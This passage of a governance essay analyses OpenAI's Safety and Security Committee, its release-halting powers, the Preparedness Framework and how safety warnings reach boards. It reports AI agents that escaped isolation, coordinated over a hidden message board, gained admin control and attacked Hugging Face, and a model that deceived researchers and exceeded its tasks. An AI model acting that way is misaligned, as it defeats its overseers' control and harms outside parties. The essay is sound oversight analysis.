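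New York and Illinois are about to add similar rules. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news outlet The Paypers, reports that New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that it will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An audit finding that a company has broken its framework would be an especially clear red flag for its board.

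This approach is weak because the companies write the frameworks themselves. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework a "watered-down version" of its older Preparedness Framework. The older document calls for stopping development when a model reaches critical capability in certain areas, and for working with outside testers. The newer one, written to comply with SB 53 and European rules, omits the commitment to stop and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. It also mostly covers models released to outsiders, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. A board worried about liability has a reason to prefer vague promises. California lets a company revise its framework if it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

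The fines are also small for companies of this size. A derivative suit can recover only what the company itself lost, so a disaster that mostly hurts outsiders might produce a modest claim unless the company is then sued or loses customers.

### The first AI cases

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. The closest case from a large technology company was an $8 billion stockholder claim over privacy at Meta, which went to trial in July 2025. Yehonatan Shiman notes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that it was perhaps the first oversight claim against a public company's directors to reach trial. The parties settled on the second day, so the judge never ruled on what the directors had known.

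Lawyers writing about AI mostly expect courts to apply the existing test. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Pierluigi Matera starts from the same two kinds of breach and requirement of bad faith. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* argues that the board needs a company-wide view of AI risk, not just scattered controls run by operating staff. It also notes that boards have less guidance on AI than on financial reporting, where regulations specify who can sit on an audit committee. Bongiorno and colleagues add that monitoring is harder because it is often difficult to understand why an AI system behaves as it does. That difficulty could help directors in court, because failing to act on a warning that nobody could interpret is weak evidence of bad faith.

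The Hugging Face breach shows how such a case might develop. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed in May 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. In late June, responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. The public does not know whether the SSC heard about any of this in time.

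A claim that the board had no system for overseeing safety would be difficult because the SSC exists and reviews safety. A claim that directors ignored warnings would require evidence that they learned of a likely legal violation and chose to do nothing. If the warnings never reached the board, the directors would probably escape liability, though the officers who received them might not.

### Who can sue

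Any stockholder of a Delaware public benefit corporation can try to bring an ordinary oversight claim. Suing the directors for failing to balance profit against the company's public purpose is harder. Section 367 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires the plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the shares together or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million in shares if that is less. Not For Private Gain puts the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group at close to $200 billion. If that stake is still about 26%, plaintiffs would need roughly $15 billion in shares to bring such a suit today. A stock market listing, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner, would lower the threshold to $2 million and allow many more stockholders to sue.

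Members of the public cannot sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. Under section 365, directors do not owe a duty to people merely because that purpose benefits them. A person harmed by a model may still have an ordinary injury claim against the company.

The Foundation is well above the 2% threshold and has a charitable reason to sue if the Group neglects safety. But as of September 2026, all but one of its directors also sat on the Group's board, so they would be deciding whether to sue themselves.

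State attorneys general, who represent the public's interest in charitable assets, are mainly responsible for enforcing the duties of nonprofit directors. A nonprofit's directors can sometimes sue too, but members of the public generally cannot. In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware got 20 concessions from OpenAI before letting it restructure, including a rule that the Group's directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. An attorney general enforcing a charity's purpose does not have to show that stockholders lost money, which avoids one of the main limits of a derivative suit.

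An attorney general still has to find out what happened and decide that it is worth pursuing. Much of the evidence about how OpenAI follows the 2025 agreements is not public, and Not For Private Gain has urged both offices to examine closely the company's first annual report on its mission. In California, the same official enforces charity law and SB 53, so a reluctant attorney general could leave both laws unenforced.

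## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its powers

OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model. The committee had no such power when the board created it in May 2024, and gained its present powers in September 2024 and October 2025. Both times, the wording left some doubt about what would happen if the committee and the company disagreed.

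| Date | What the SSC may do | Place on the five-step scale | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Make recommendations to the full board | Advice to the board | The chief executive or the full board |
| September 2024 | Receive safety briefings and, "along with the full board", delay a release | At least a right to information and review, and possibly delegated authority | The full board |
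| October 2025 | Use an "effective approval right" and halt a release | Approval right held by a separate body | The Foundation's board, but nobody at the Group |

### From adviser to overseer

Altman, the chief executive, sat on the original committee. He therefore helped write advice about his own company's safety practices and then, as a member of the full board, helped decide whether to accept it. OpenAI had just begun training its next frontier model when it announced the committee, but the committee's brief included no power to stop that training.

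After the committee's 90-day review, OpenAI turned the SSC into what it called an "independent Board oversight committee". Altman and the senior employees left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. By then, the committee had already reviewed the safety criteria and test results for a model called o1.

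The new committee would oversee model launches "along with the full board", including the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. If the phrase means that either body could order a delay, the SSC had delegated authority. But if the two had to act together, the committee needed the support of a board majority and would have had little more power than a well-informed adviser. The board had set out the committee's authority the day before the announcement in a unanimous written consent, a resolution that every director approves in writing without a meeting. That document should settle the question, but OpenAI has not published it.

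### What the attorneys general secured

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI promised in order to restructure. Paragraphs 8 to 11 deal with safety decisions.

Paragraph 8 says the Group's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule also covers what SSC members do on the committee. A stockholder who lost money on a delayed release at an ordinary public benefit corporation could argue that the directors had given profit too little weight, but that argument should fail at OpenAI. A director also can't lawfully vote to release a model just because a competitor might otherwise take the company's customers.

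This still leaves plenty of room for disagreement. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. A director may sincerely believe that humanity will be better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and so vote for a quick release. Paragraph 8 also covers only directors and committee members, not officers, although under OpenAI's rules the chief executive normally makes the final decision on a release.

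Paragraph 9 keeps the SSC in the nonprofit Foundation rather than the Group. This creates a legal problem, because a board can delegate to a committee only the powers it has, and the Foundation's board does not run the Group's business. To solve this, the Foundation and the Group must sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security, in line with "current practice" before the restructuring. Because the Foundation is a stockholder, section 122(18) probably protects this contract from a challenge under section 141(a).

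The word "effective" could mean that the right has to work in practice, or that the contract gives the committee something short of a formal approval right, such as a power to object, with much the same result. The reference to "current practice" suggests that the parties were mostly writing down what the committee already did. In an interview a few days later for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter similarly described the agreements as largely confirming that the committee would keep its existing authority.

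The memorandum separately lists six things the Group cannot do without the Foundation's written approval, including changing its mission and selling material assets. Releasing a model is not one of them. If the Group released a model over the committee's objection, it would mainly breach the contract described in paragraph 9.

Paragraph 10 requires the chair to be a director of the Foundation but not of the Group. The chair can attend all meetings of the Group's board and its committees, and receives everything the Group's directors regularly receive, along with any additional information they get about safety and security. As an observer, the chair has no vote at these meetings but may hear about a planned launch weeks ahead. The chair's right to information does not cover anything that management also withholds from the Group's directors.

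The SSC's strongest power, set out in paragraph 11, is to require measures to reduce a risk, up to stopping a release, even if the model is within the risk thresholds in OpenAI's rules. If the committee could only enforce those thresholds, management could answer any objection by showing that the model had passed. In the Friday release example, the committee objected that a weak test had produced a low score. Paragraph 11 allows it to hold the model because it finds the test unconvincing, without having to prove that a better test would have produced a higher score.

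Delaware secured the same power. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the SSC as "a critical decision maker on safety and security issues". At a trial in May 2026, a lawyer asked OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. According to Not For Private Gain, Taylor emphasized the Group instead, replying that it is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Because the question was about research staff, his answer may not have been a considered view of the SSC.

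On paper, the October 2025 agreements put the SSC on the fourth step of the scale, because neither the Group's managers nor its board can overrule it. The Foundation also has direct control, the fifth step, because it can appoint and remove the Group's directors. The SSC cannot use that power alone because it belongs to the Foundation's full board.

The committee is less protected from the Foundation's board, which created it by resolution and could presumably narrow its powers the same way. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board. Under paragraph 11, the SSC "will continue to have" its authority, but the Foundation must give California advance notice of "any material changes" to that authority, which seems to assume that changes are possible. The memorandum sets no notice period for such changes and gives the attorney general no veto over them, though the Foundation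 must give at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control of the Group.

California has some means of enforcing the memorandum, which stays in force until both sides agree in writing to end it. A San Francisco court has jurisdiction over disputes. If the board stripped the SSC of its power to halt releases, it would therefore risk a lawsuit from the state, which an ordinary company would rarely face for repealing a committee's veto.

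### The decision chain in the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's main public account of how it decides on a release is version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which dates from April 2025, before these agreements. It sets out the following chain.

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and submit the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The thresholds are called High and Critical. If the evidence is too thin, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts.
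3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff describe the planned safeguards in a Safeguards Report. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
4. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains.
5. The SSC can see how the process works, review decisions and require reports from leadership.
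6. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary".

Everything before the fifth step depends on the chief executive. Leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair to one-year terms, and the chair makes the group's final decisions when needed. Leadership can also decide without the group. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster", so it cannot delay a launch by failing to reach a view. The group should also try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". In the Friday example, the group could tell the chief executive that the hacking test was inadequate, and the chief executive could still release the model that afternoon.

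Under the framework, the SSC is no higher than the second step of the scale, because it receives information and conducts reviews, while the board has the power to reverse decisions. This conflicts with paragraph 11, which lets the committee itself halt a release. The agreements should prevail in a dispute, since they bind OpenAI and the framework is a company policy that OpenAI can change. But a manager preparing a launch is more likely to work from the framework, and someone who followed it literally would treat a committee objection as a matter for the full board.

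The framework also seems to fall short of an earlier promise. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that it would build an integrated safety framework with clear criteria for launches, and that the SSC would approve it. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and leadership decides on them. The SSC may have approved the 2025 version privately, but the text does not require it to approve the next one.

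This matters because the rules themselves contain some of the most important choices. For example, if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements. OpenAI would have to confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. Those judgments are difficult to make while losing customers to that competitor. The framework does not reserve them for the SSC, although paragraph 11 would presumably let the committee insist on the original safeguards.

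OpenAI expected to review the framework at least once a year. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the document. In November it published a separate account of its safeguards from training to deployment, but it does not seem to have issued a new version of the framework by early December. The April 2025 text therefore still appears to be current, even though it describes a company with one board and no approval right.

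### How the newer framework compares

OpenAI had a chance to describe the SSC's new powers when it published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. The two documents differ in several ways.

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
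| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Models used only in-house | Major new agents, and models that reach Critical during development | Some models, for the risk that they get around oversight |
| Who decides on release | The chief executive or a designee | Refers readers to the Preparedness Framework |
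| Role of the SSC | Sees the process, reviews decisions, requires reports | Receives material updates to the document "for oversight" |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework "watered-down", which is fair about internal use and stopping development but less fair about the range of harms. The newer document covers much smaller disasters. It also includes harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had moved out of the Preparedness Framework, where it was called persuasion. But OpenAI's approach to manipulation is still exploratory and relies mainly on monitoring after release.

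The newer framework adds very little on who decides. It makes one OpenAI subsidiary responsible for complying with California's law and another, in Ireland, responsible for Europe, where the Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk. For how OpenAI decides on deployment, it refers to the same appendix of the Preparedness Framework that contains the chain above. It correctly identifies the SSC as a committee of the Foundation's board, but the company only has to present material changes to the committee, not obtain its vote. The framework was published seven months after the agreements with the attorneys general and does not mention the approval right.

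OpenAI also confirmed that the older chain still applied, writing in its announcement of the new framework that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it handles the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

### How the committee has used its power

For almost two years the public had no evidence that the SSC had delayed anything. When O'Brien asked in November 2025 whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings were confidential. He described only its powers, which included the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

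Kolter gave more detail under oath in May 2026, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought over the company's direction. In the passage that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". He said that on many other occasions it had asked questions or wanted more data before its final review, which had also delayed the model. He also said that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

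This is the best public evidence that the SSC has real influence. The mention of a final review suggests that launches normally wait for the committee to finish. If so, the committee works in practice much like a body whose approval the company needs, and it can delay a model by asking for another test. Management would then have to provide the data or launch without the review.

The testimony is less clear about conflict between the committee and management. Kolter said the committee "requested" delays, which implies that someone else had to grant them. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers accept the committee's authority. It could also mean that the committee asked only for delays that management found acceptable, perhaps a week or two on a model that was already late. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, what changed as a result,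 or whether the two formal requests came before or after the October 2025 agreements. Nobody outside OpenAI can say what would happen if the committee insisted on a delay and the chief executive refused.

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was a much bigger decision and has a longer public record. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and disclosed that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, which it now considered sufficient.

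OpenAI released the model two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations got access first, and OpenAI promised the model to paying customers "in the coming days". Its most advanced cybersecurity abilities remained restricted to a small group of testers.

OpenAI has not said publicly who made these decisions. Its statements of August 18 and September 1 use "we" throughout and do not mention the SSC. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, describes Astra's abilities and safeguards in some detail but does not identify who approved the launch. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he designated should have given that approval, acting on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. The SSC probably also reviewed the model, given what Kolter said about its practice, but it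 is not known whether the committee asked for any of the delays.

The Astra case also raised a question that the framework does not answer. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical-level model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising safeguards as it needed them. OpenAI can reply that it did specify controls in August. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encryption of the model's saved versions, monitoring whenever the model used tools, and behavioral tests the model had to pass before wider internal use. OpenAI also paused work that did not comply.

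The August controls were concrete and demanding, with monitoring alone using computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored. But some work on Astra continued under the new controls before OpenAI had revised its framework, so somebody must have decided that this was consistent with a rule to halt. An approval right over safety decisions should cover that kind of judgment. The company has not disclosed whether the SSC made the decision, agreed to it or learned of it afterward.

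OpenAI has been clearer about who can stop a training run in an emergency. Under the monitoring rules it described in August, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. No board committee could respond that quickly, so it makes sense for staff to have this authority. Deciding when to restart is harder, and OpenAI has not said who made that decision for the run that resumed on August 28.

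On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had planned to launch the model in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks they gave it. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) presents the decision as a delay, so it is not entirely clear whether OpenAI abandoned the model or only postponed it.

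The reported problems show why paragraph 11 matters. The framework's thresholds measure a model's capabilities, but a model can be much less trustworthy than the last one without being more capable. The SSC could have halted GPT-6.1 Astra on that basis even if the model had crossed no new threshold. However, the coverage attributes the decision to hold the model simply to OpenAI. If management had already made that decision, the committee did not need to use its power. The case therefore doesn't show whether the SSC works.

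### What remains unpublished

OpenAI has not published two documents that would resolve many of the remaining questions about the SSC's powers: the board's written consent of September 15, 2024, and the contract between the Foundation and the Group. It has to give the contract and any material amendments to California's attorney general. Not For Private Gain points out that the company has not confirmed in public that the contractual right is still in place.

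The most important uncertainty is whether the SSC can stop a training run. The California Attorney General quotes only one line of the consent, which gives the SSC oversight of safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment", and development normally includes training. The approval right covers the Group's actions on safety and security "as described above", so it seems to have the same scope. But the power in paragraph 11 extends "up to and including" halting a release. One could read this to mean that halting a release is the most drastic step available, so the committee could demand better isolation for a training run but could not stop it. One could also argue that pausing a run is another way of reducing risk, so the committee could order it. A company with billions of dollars committed to a run would have good reason to prefer the narrower reading.

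Internal use raises a similar problem. The Preparedness Framework treats giving a powerful new agent to OpenAI's own employees as a deployment, but most people would not call it a release. If "release" means making a model available to customers, the committee's clearest power may not apply until employees have been using the model for months. It is not known whether OpenAI needed the committee's approval for the internal tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

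It is also unclear whether a release can proceed if the committee does not act. The memorandum describes both a right to approve releases and a power to halt them. If the committee's four members split evenly, a release that needed their approval would be blocked, but one that they could only halt would go ahead. The contract may also let the chair act alone between meetings, or treat silence after a certain number of days as consent. Such terms are common in business contracts and could decide a dispute over a launch planned for the same week.

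Nothing public defines "safety and security" either. Kolter takes a broad view, telling O'Brien that the committee's work covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from bioweapons and the theft of model weights to chatbots' effects on people's mental health. Under such a view, a change to how ChatGPT talks to teenagers might need the committee's approval, even if OpenAI had not trained a new model. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which could raise safety questions without involving a release. The Group might define the term much more narrowly when a product is at stake.

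It is also unclear how long the right lasts and how the Foundation could enforce it. The Foundation's power to appoint the Group's directors lasts as long as it holds a special class of shares, but the memorandum sets no such term for the SSC's contract. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights will survive a stock market listing. The contract might give the Foundation an express right to a court order stopping a release. Even then, the committee is not described as a party to the contract, so the Foundation's board might have to decide whether to go to court on its behalf.

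## How information shapes who really decides

The SSC can halt a release only if it learns in time that something is wrong. Most of what it knows about OpenAI's models presumably comes from the managers whose decisions it reviews, so it could have very little influence even with a strong veto.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of this problem. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. Someone with formal authority lacks real authority when they know much less than the person making the proposal. The model has a principal, who is in charge, and an agent, who works for her. One of the paper's examples is a board and its management.

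The agent looks for a project to propose. There are at least three candidates, which look identical until someone investigates, and at least one would badly hurt each party. Neither party wants to pick at random, so if neither learns anything, they do nothing and both get zero. The principal's favorite project is worth $B$ to her, and the agent's favorite is worth $b$ to him. If his favorite goes ahead, she gets $\alpha B$ on average. If hers goes ahead, he gets $\beta b$. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are above 0 and at most 1, and they measure how closely the two parties' interests agree.

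Both parties choose how hard to investigate. The principal learns everything about the projects with probability $E$, at a cost of $g_P(E)$, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent learns everything with probability $e$, at a cost of $g_A(e)$. They cannot agree in advance on which project to choose, only on who will choose it. In the basic version the agent earns a fixed wage, so bonuses play no part. If the principal has formal authority, the expected payoffs are:

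$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

$$u_A = E\beta b + (1-E)\,e\,b - g_A(e)$$

The first term in each line covers cases where the principal is informed and picks her own favorite. The second covers cases where only the agent is informed. The principal then accepts his proposal, because $\alpha B$ is better than nothing, so he has real authority with probability $(1-E)e$. If a board is informed a tenth of the time and its managers nine-tenths of the time, the managers' proposal prevails in 81% of cases, even though the board could lawfully overrule it every time.

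If the principal hands formal authority to the agent, his knowledge counts first and hers matters only when he has none:

$$u_P^d = e\,\alpha B + (1-e)EB - g_P(E)$$

$$u_A^d = e\,b + (1-e)E\beta b - g_A(e)$$

An agent has more reason to investigate when nobody can overrule its decisions, but the principal then has less. A safety committee with the final say should therefore study a model harder than a committee whose advice the board may ignore, but the other directors will study it less.

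The model also gives a reason not to supervise too closely. The agent's effort satisfies $(1-E)b = g_A'(e)$, so he works less as the principal becomes more likely to overrule him. She may therefore try to build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. Such restraint is one innocent explanation for why the SSC had formally requested only two delays by May 2026. Aghion and Tirole add that when the principal is policing known kinds of misconduct, more checking improves behavior. In safety work, a committee can police a tester who skips a required step, but it depends on staff to take the initiative in thinking of new ways a model might fail.

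For AI releases, the most doubtful assumption is that $\alpha$ is above zero, meaning the agent's favorite project is never bad for the principal on average. Under this assumption, an uninformed board can reasonably approve the project. The assumption fails when a model is dangerous. Aghion and Tirole discuss a variant in which one of the serious projects would cause the principal a loss. She can refuse to approve anything until the agent proves that his proposal is not the harmful one. This works only if he provides "hard" information, which she can verify, rather than "soft" information, which is just his recommendation. A safety committee with little expertise can still use an approval right this way, but it has to recognize what counts as proof. In the Friday release example, the model's low hacking score looked like hard information but proved very little.

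Overload and urgency also shift real authority to the agent. A principal with many subordinates has less time for each. When a product will soon be obsolete, she checks it only briefly, and if she trusts the agent enough, she does not check it at all. An agent with a self-serving proposal may gain by submitting it late, though the delay might make her suspicious. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. A committee faces similar pressure when competitors may match a frontier model within months.

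### When neither the board nor the committee knows enough

In Aghion and Tirole's model, nothing happens if nobody is informed, but an AI company may release an AI system anyway. The following example uses invented numbers and is not from their paper.

Suppose the full board has a 0.1 probability of working out for itself whether a model is safe, and the safety committee has a 0.7 probability of doing so, independently of the board. The board follows its own judgment if it has one. Otherwise it follows the committee's advice, if the committee has worked out whether the model is safe. If neither has, the company's default rule applies. The second column repeats the calculation with the committee's probability lowered to 0.2.

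| What settles the decision | Committee informed 70% of the time | Committee informed 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The board's own judgment | 10% | 10% |
| The committee's advice | 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% |
| The default rule | 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% |

The committee has the same formal powers in both columns, so an outsider who read its charter could not tell whether its advice settled most decisions or fewer than one in five.

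Suppose the company considers 100 releases, of which 20 would be unsafe. Assume that anyone who understands a model judges it correctly, and that unsafe models are no harder to understand than safe ones. Under a rule of "release unless stopped", about 5 unsafe models go out with the well-informed committee and about 14 with the poorly informed one. Under "no release without approval", no unsafe models go out with either committee, but the company holds back about 22 of the 80 safe models with the well-informed committee and about 58 with the poorly informed one.

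If models are released unless the board committee stops them, the public bears most of the risk of the committee's ignorance, and the company may never notice how little the committee understood. If release requires the committee's approval, the company loses money every week the committee remains confused. Management then has a good reason to send test results early and pay for expert staff, but also a reason to press the committee to approve models it has not understood. If the committee gives in, the approval rule has the same effect as releasing models by default.

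Aghion and Tirole's model shows when managers will volunteer information. If the principal has formal authority, the agent gains from helping her investigate only if $\beta$ is greater than $e$. A manager who is already well informed (high $e$) and expects the committee to prefer something else (low $\beta$) does better by keeping quiet, because an uninformed committee goes along with the proposal. The manager loses this advantage if the committee refuses to approve anything it does not understand.

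Stopping a model after release is harder still. Aghion and Tirole analyze an arrangement in which the agent can start a project without permission and the principal can stop it later, but only at a loss. The principal then intervenes only if the stakes justify that loss. Once millions of customers use a model, a committee may tolerate a problem that would have led it to delay the launch.

Assuming that the board and the committee learn independently is optimistic, because both may be reading the same management report. If the board understands only models that the committee also understands, the default rule decides 80% of cases when the committee is poorly informed, up from 72% with independent learning. A misleading report is worse, because the directors will think they are informed.

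### How a warning gets lost on the way up

Bad news about a model usually starts with a tester or an engineer and passes through several people before it reaches a director. In the Friday example, the testers know they gave the model only a few attempts and no outside tools. They mention this on page 30 of their full write-up. A manager condenses the write-up into two pages for the chief executive, which say that the model failed to break into the test network but leave out the number of attempts. The committee gets one slide, and if it approves the release, the full board may hear only that the safety review is complete.

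If a warning has an 80% chance of being passed on at each of four handoffs, it reaches the board only 41% of the time, even though nobody in the chain has lied and each summary is reasonable by itself.

Some information never enters the reporting chain because nobody runs the test or records the result. Staff may notice something odd without realizing that it matters, or treat a safety problem as a technical fault. Reporting a problem late can do as much damage as not reporting it. At OpenAI, management largely controls these early stages.

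A committee can depend less on the reporting chain by getting information from other sources. In some drug trials, for example, an outside data monitoring committee sees the results directly while the trial is running. Large companies more often use internal auditors.

### Three lines of defense and internal audit

Banks and many other companies divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defense. The first is the people who build and run the products and manage risks as part of their daily work. The second is specialist staff in areas such as risk management and compliance, who set standards and challenge the first line. The third is internal audit, a team of employees who check whether the other two are doing their jobs. Internal auditors are supposed to be independent of management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee.

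Jonas Schuett applies this scheme to AI in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). He argues that dangerous abilities can appear in models unpredictably and go unnoticed, and that developers do not seem to follow the risk practices that are standard elsewhere. Internal auditors could identify safety procedures that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they make it easier for the board to become informed, and they give it a source other than the managers who want to launch.

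Schuett acknowledges the objections that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognize a bad practice. That last problem is serious in a field with few settled standards, where an auditor can confirm that a company followed its testing protocol without knowing whether the protocol was any good. An annual audit would also miss a problem that develops over a few weeks.

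Auditors do not always need deep technical knowledge. OpenAI used software to monitor its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that this software was not running on the evaluations that led to the breach. An auditor could have found that gap by comparing a list of risky activities with a list of monitored ones.

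It is also unclear who such an auditor would report to at OpenAI. The 2025 agreements require OpenAI Group to have an Audit and Risk committee, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that it existed. The SSC belongs to the Foundation, so audit findings on safety would need to go to both committees.

OpenAI's recent reorganizations have made its second line harder to identify. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's head of safety was leaving and that the company was moving safety work into its research organization. Safety staff who work beside researchers may notice problems sooner, but they have a harder time challenging a training run when their manager is responsible for finishing it. OpenAI also broke up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* dates that decision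 to August, after the Hugging Face breach, whereas the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* dates it to just before the breach.

### Who knew what before the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach is the best-documented case of safety warnings not reaching the right people at an AI company. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
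|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | There is no public record of the team alerting senior leaders |
| June 27 | Responders traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the evaluation |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | They took the service offline and fixed the faults they had found; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
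| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led staff to connect OpenAI's models with the attack | They stopped the evaluations and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

The attack on Hugging Face took place from July 11 to 13, more than six weeks after the first sighting. The responders on June 27 knew about the message board, but OpenAI found that its existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders handling the response on July 5 and 6. The information was lost between groups of employees before it could have reached a director.

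An on-call employee had real authority over the evaluation on June 27. The evaluation would continue unless someone stopped it, so the default was to carry on even when people did not understand what they were seeing. The July 5 pause was a chance to reverse that default by requiring a senior safety official to approve the restart. The evaluations resumed two days later, before the responsible leaders understood that agents had been working together. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart.

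OpenAI accepts much of this criticism. It has acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident. It also says that some of those signs should have prompted an earlier response, but that this is clearer in hindsight. It says its current monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

It is also writing rules on which model behavior staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause an activity or approve its restart. The published outline does not specify when staff must tell the SSC. The company could easily add a requirement to notify the committee's chair within a day whenever a model gets past its isolation. That would have given the chair several weeks' notice of this incident if the team in May had recognized what it was seeing. But escalating every odd result would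 soon overload the directors, so the triggers have to be fairly narrow.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the SSC knew before July 19. Not For Private Gain asked the company to disclose how it had kept the committee informed. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked when OpenAI had learned that its agents might have used other websites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed those incidents. The office also asked about the SSC.

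OpenAI regularly ran its most capable models in hacking tests with reduced safeguards and without the monitoring it used elsewhere. A committee could have questioned this practice at an ordinary meeting, so whether the SSC knew about it is a fairer test of oversight than whether the SSC caught a security alert on a Saturday in June. It would be unreasonable to expect that of part-time directors.

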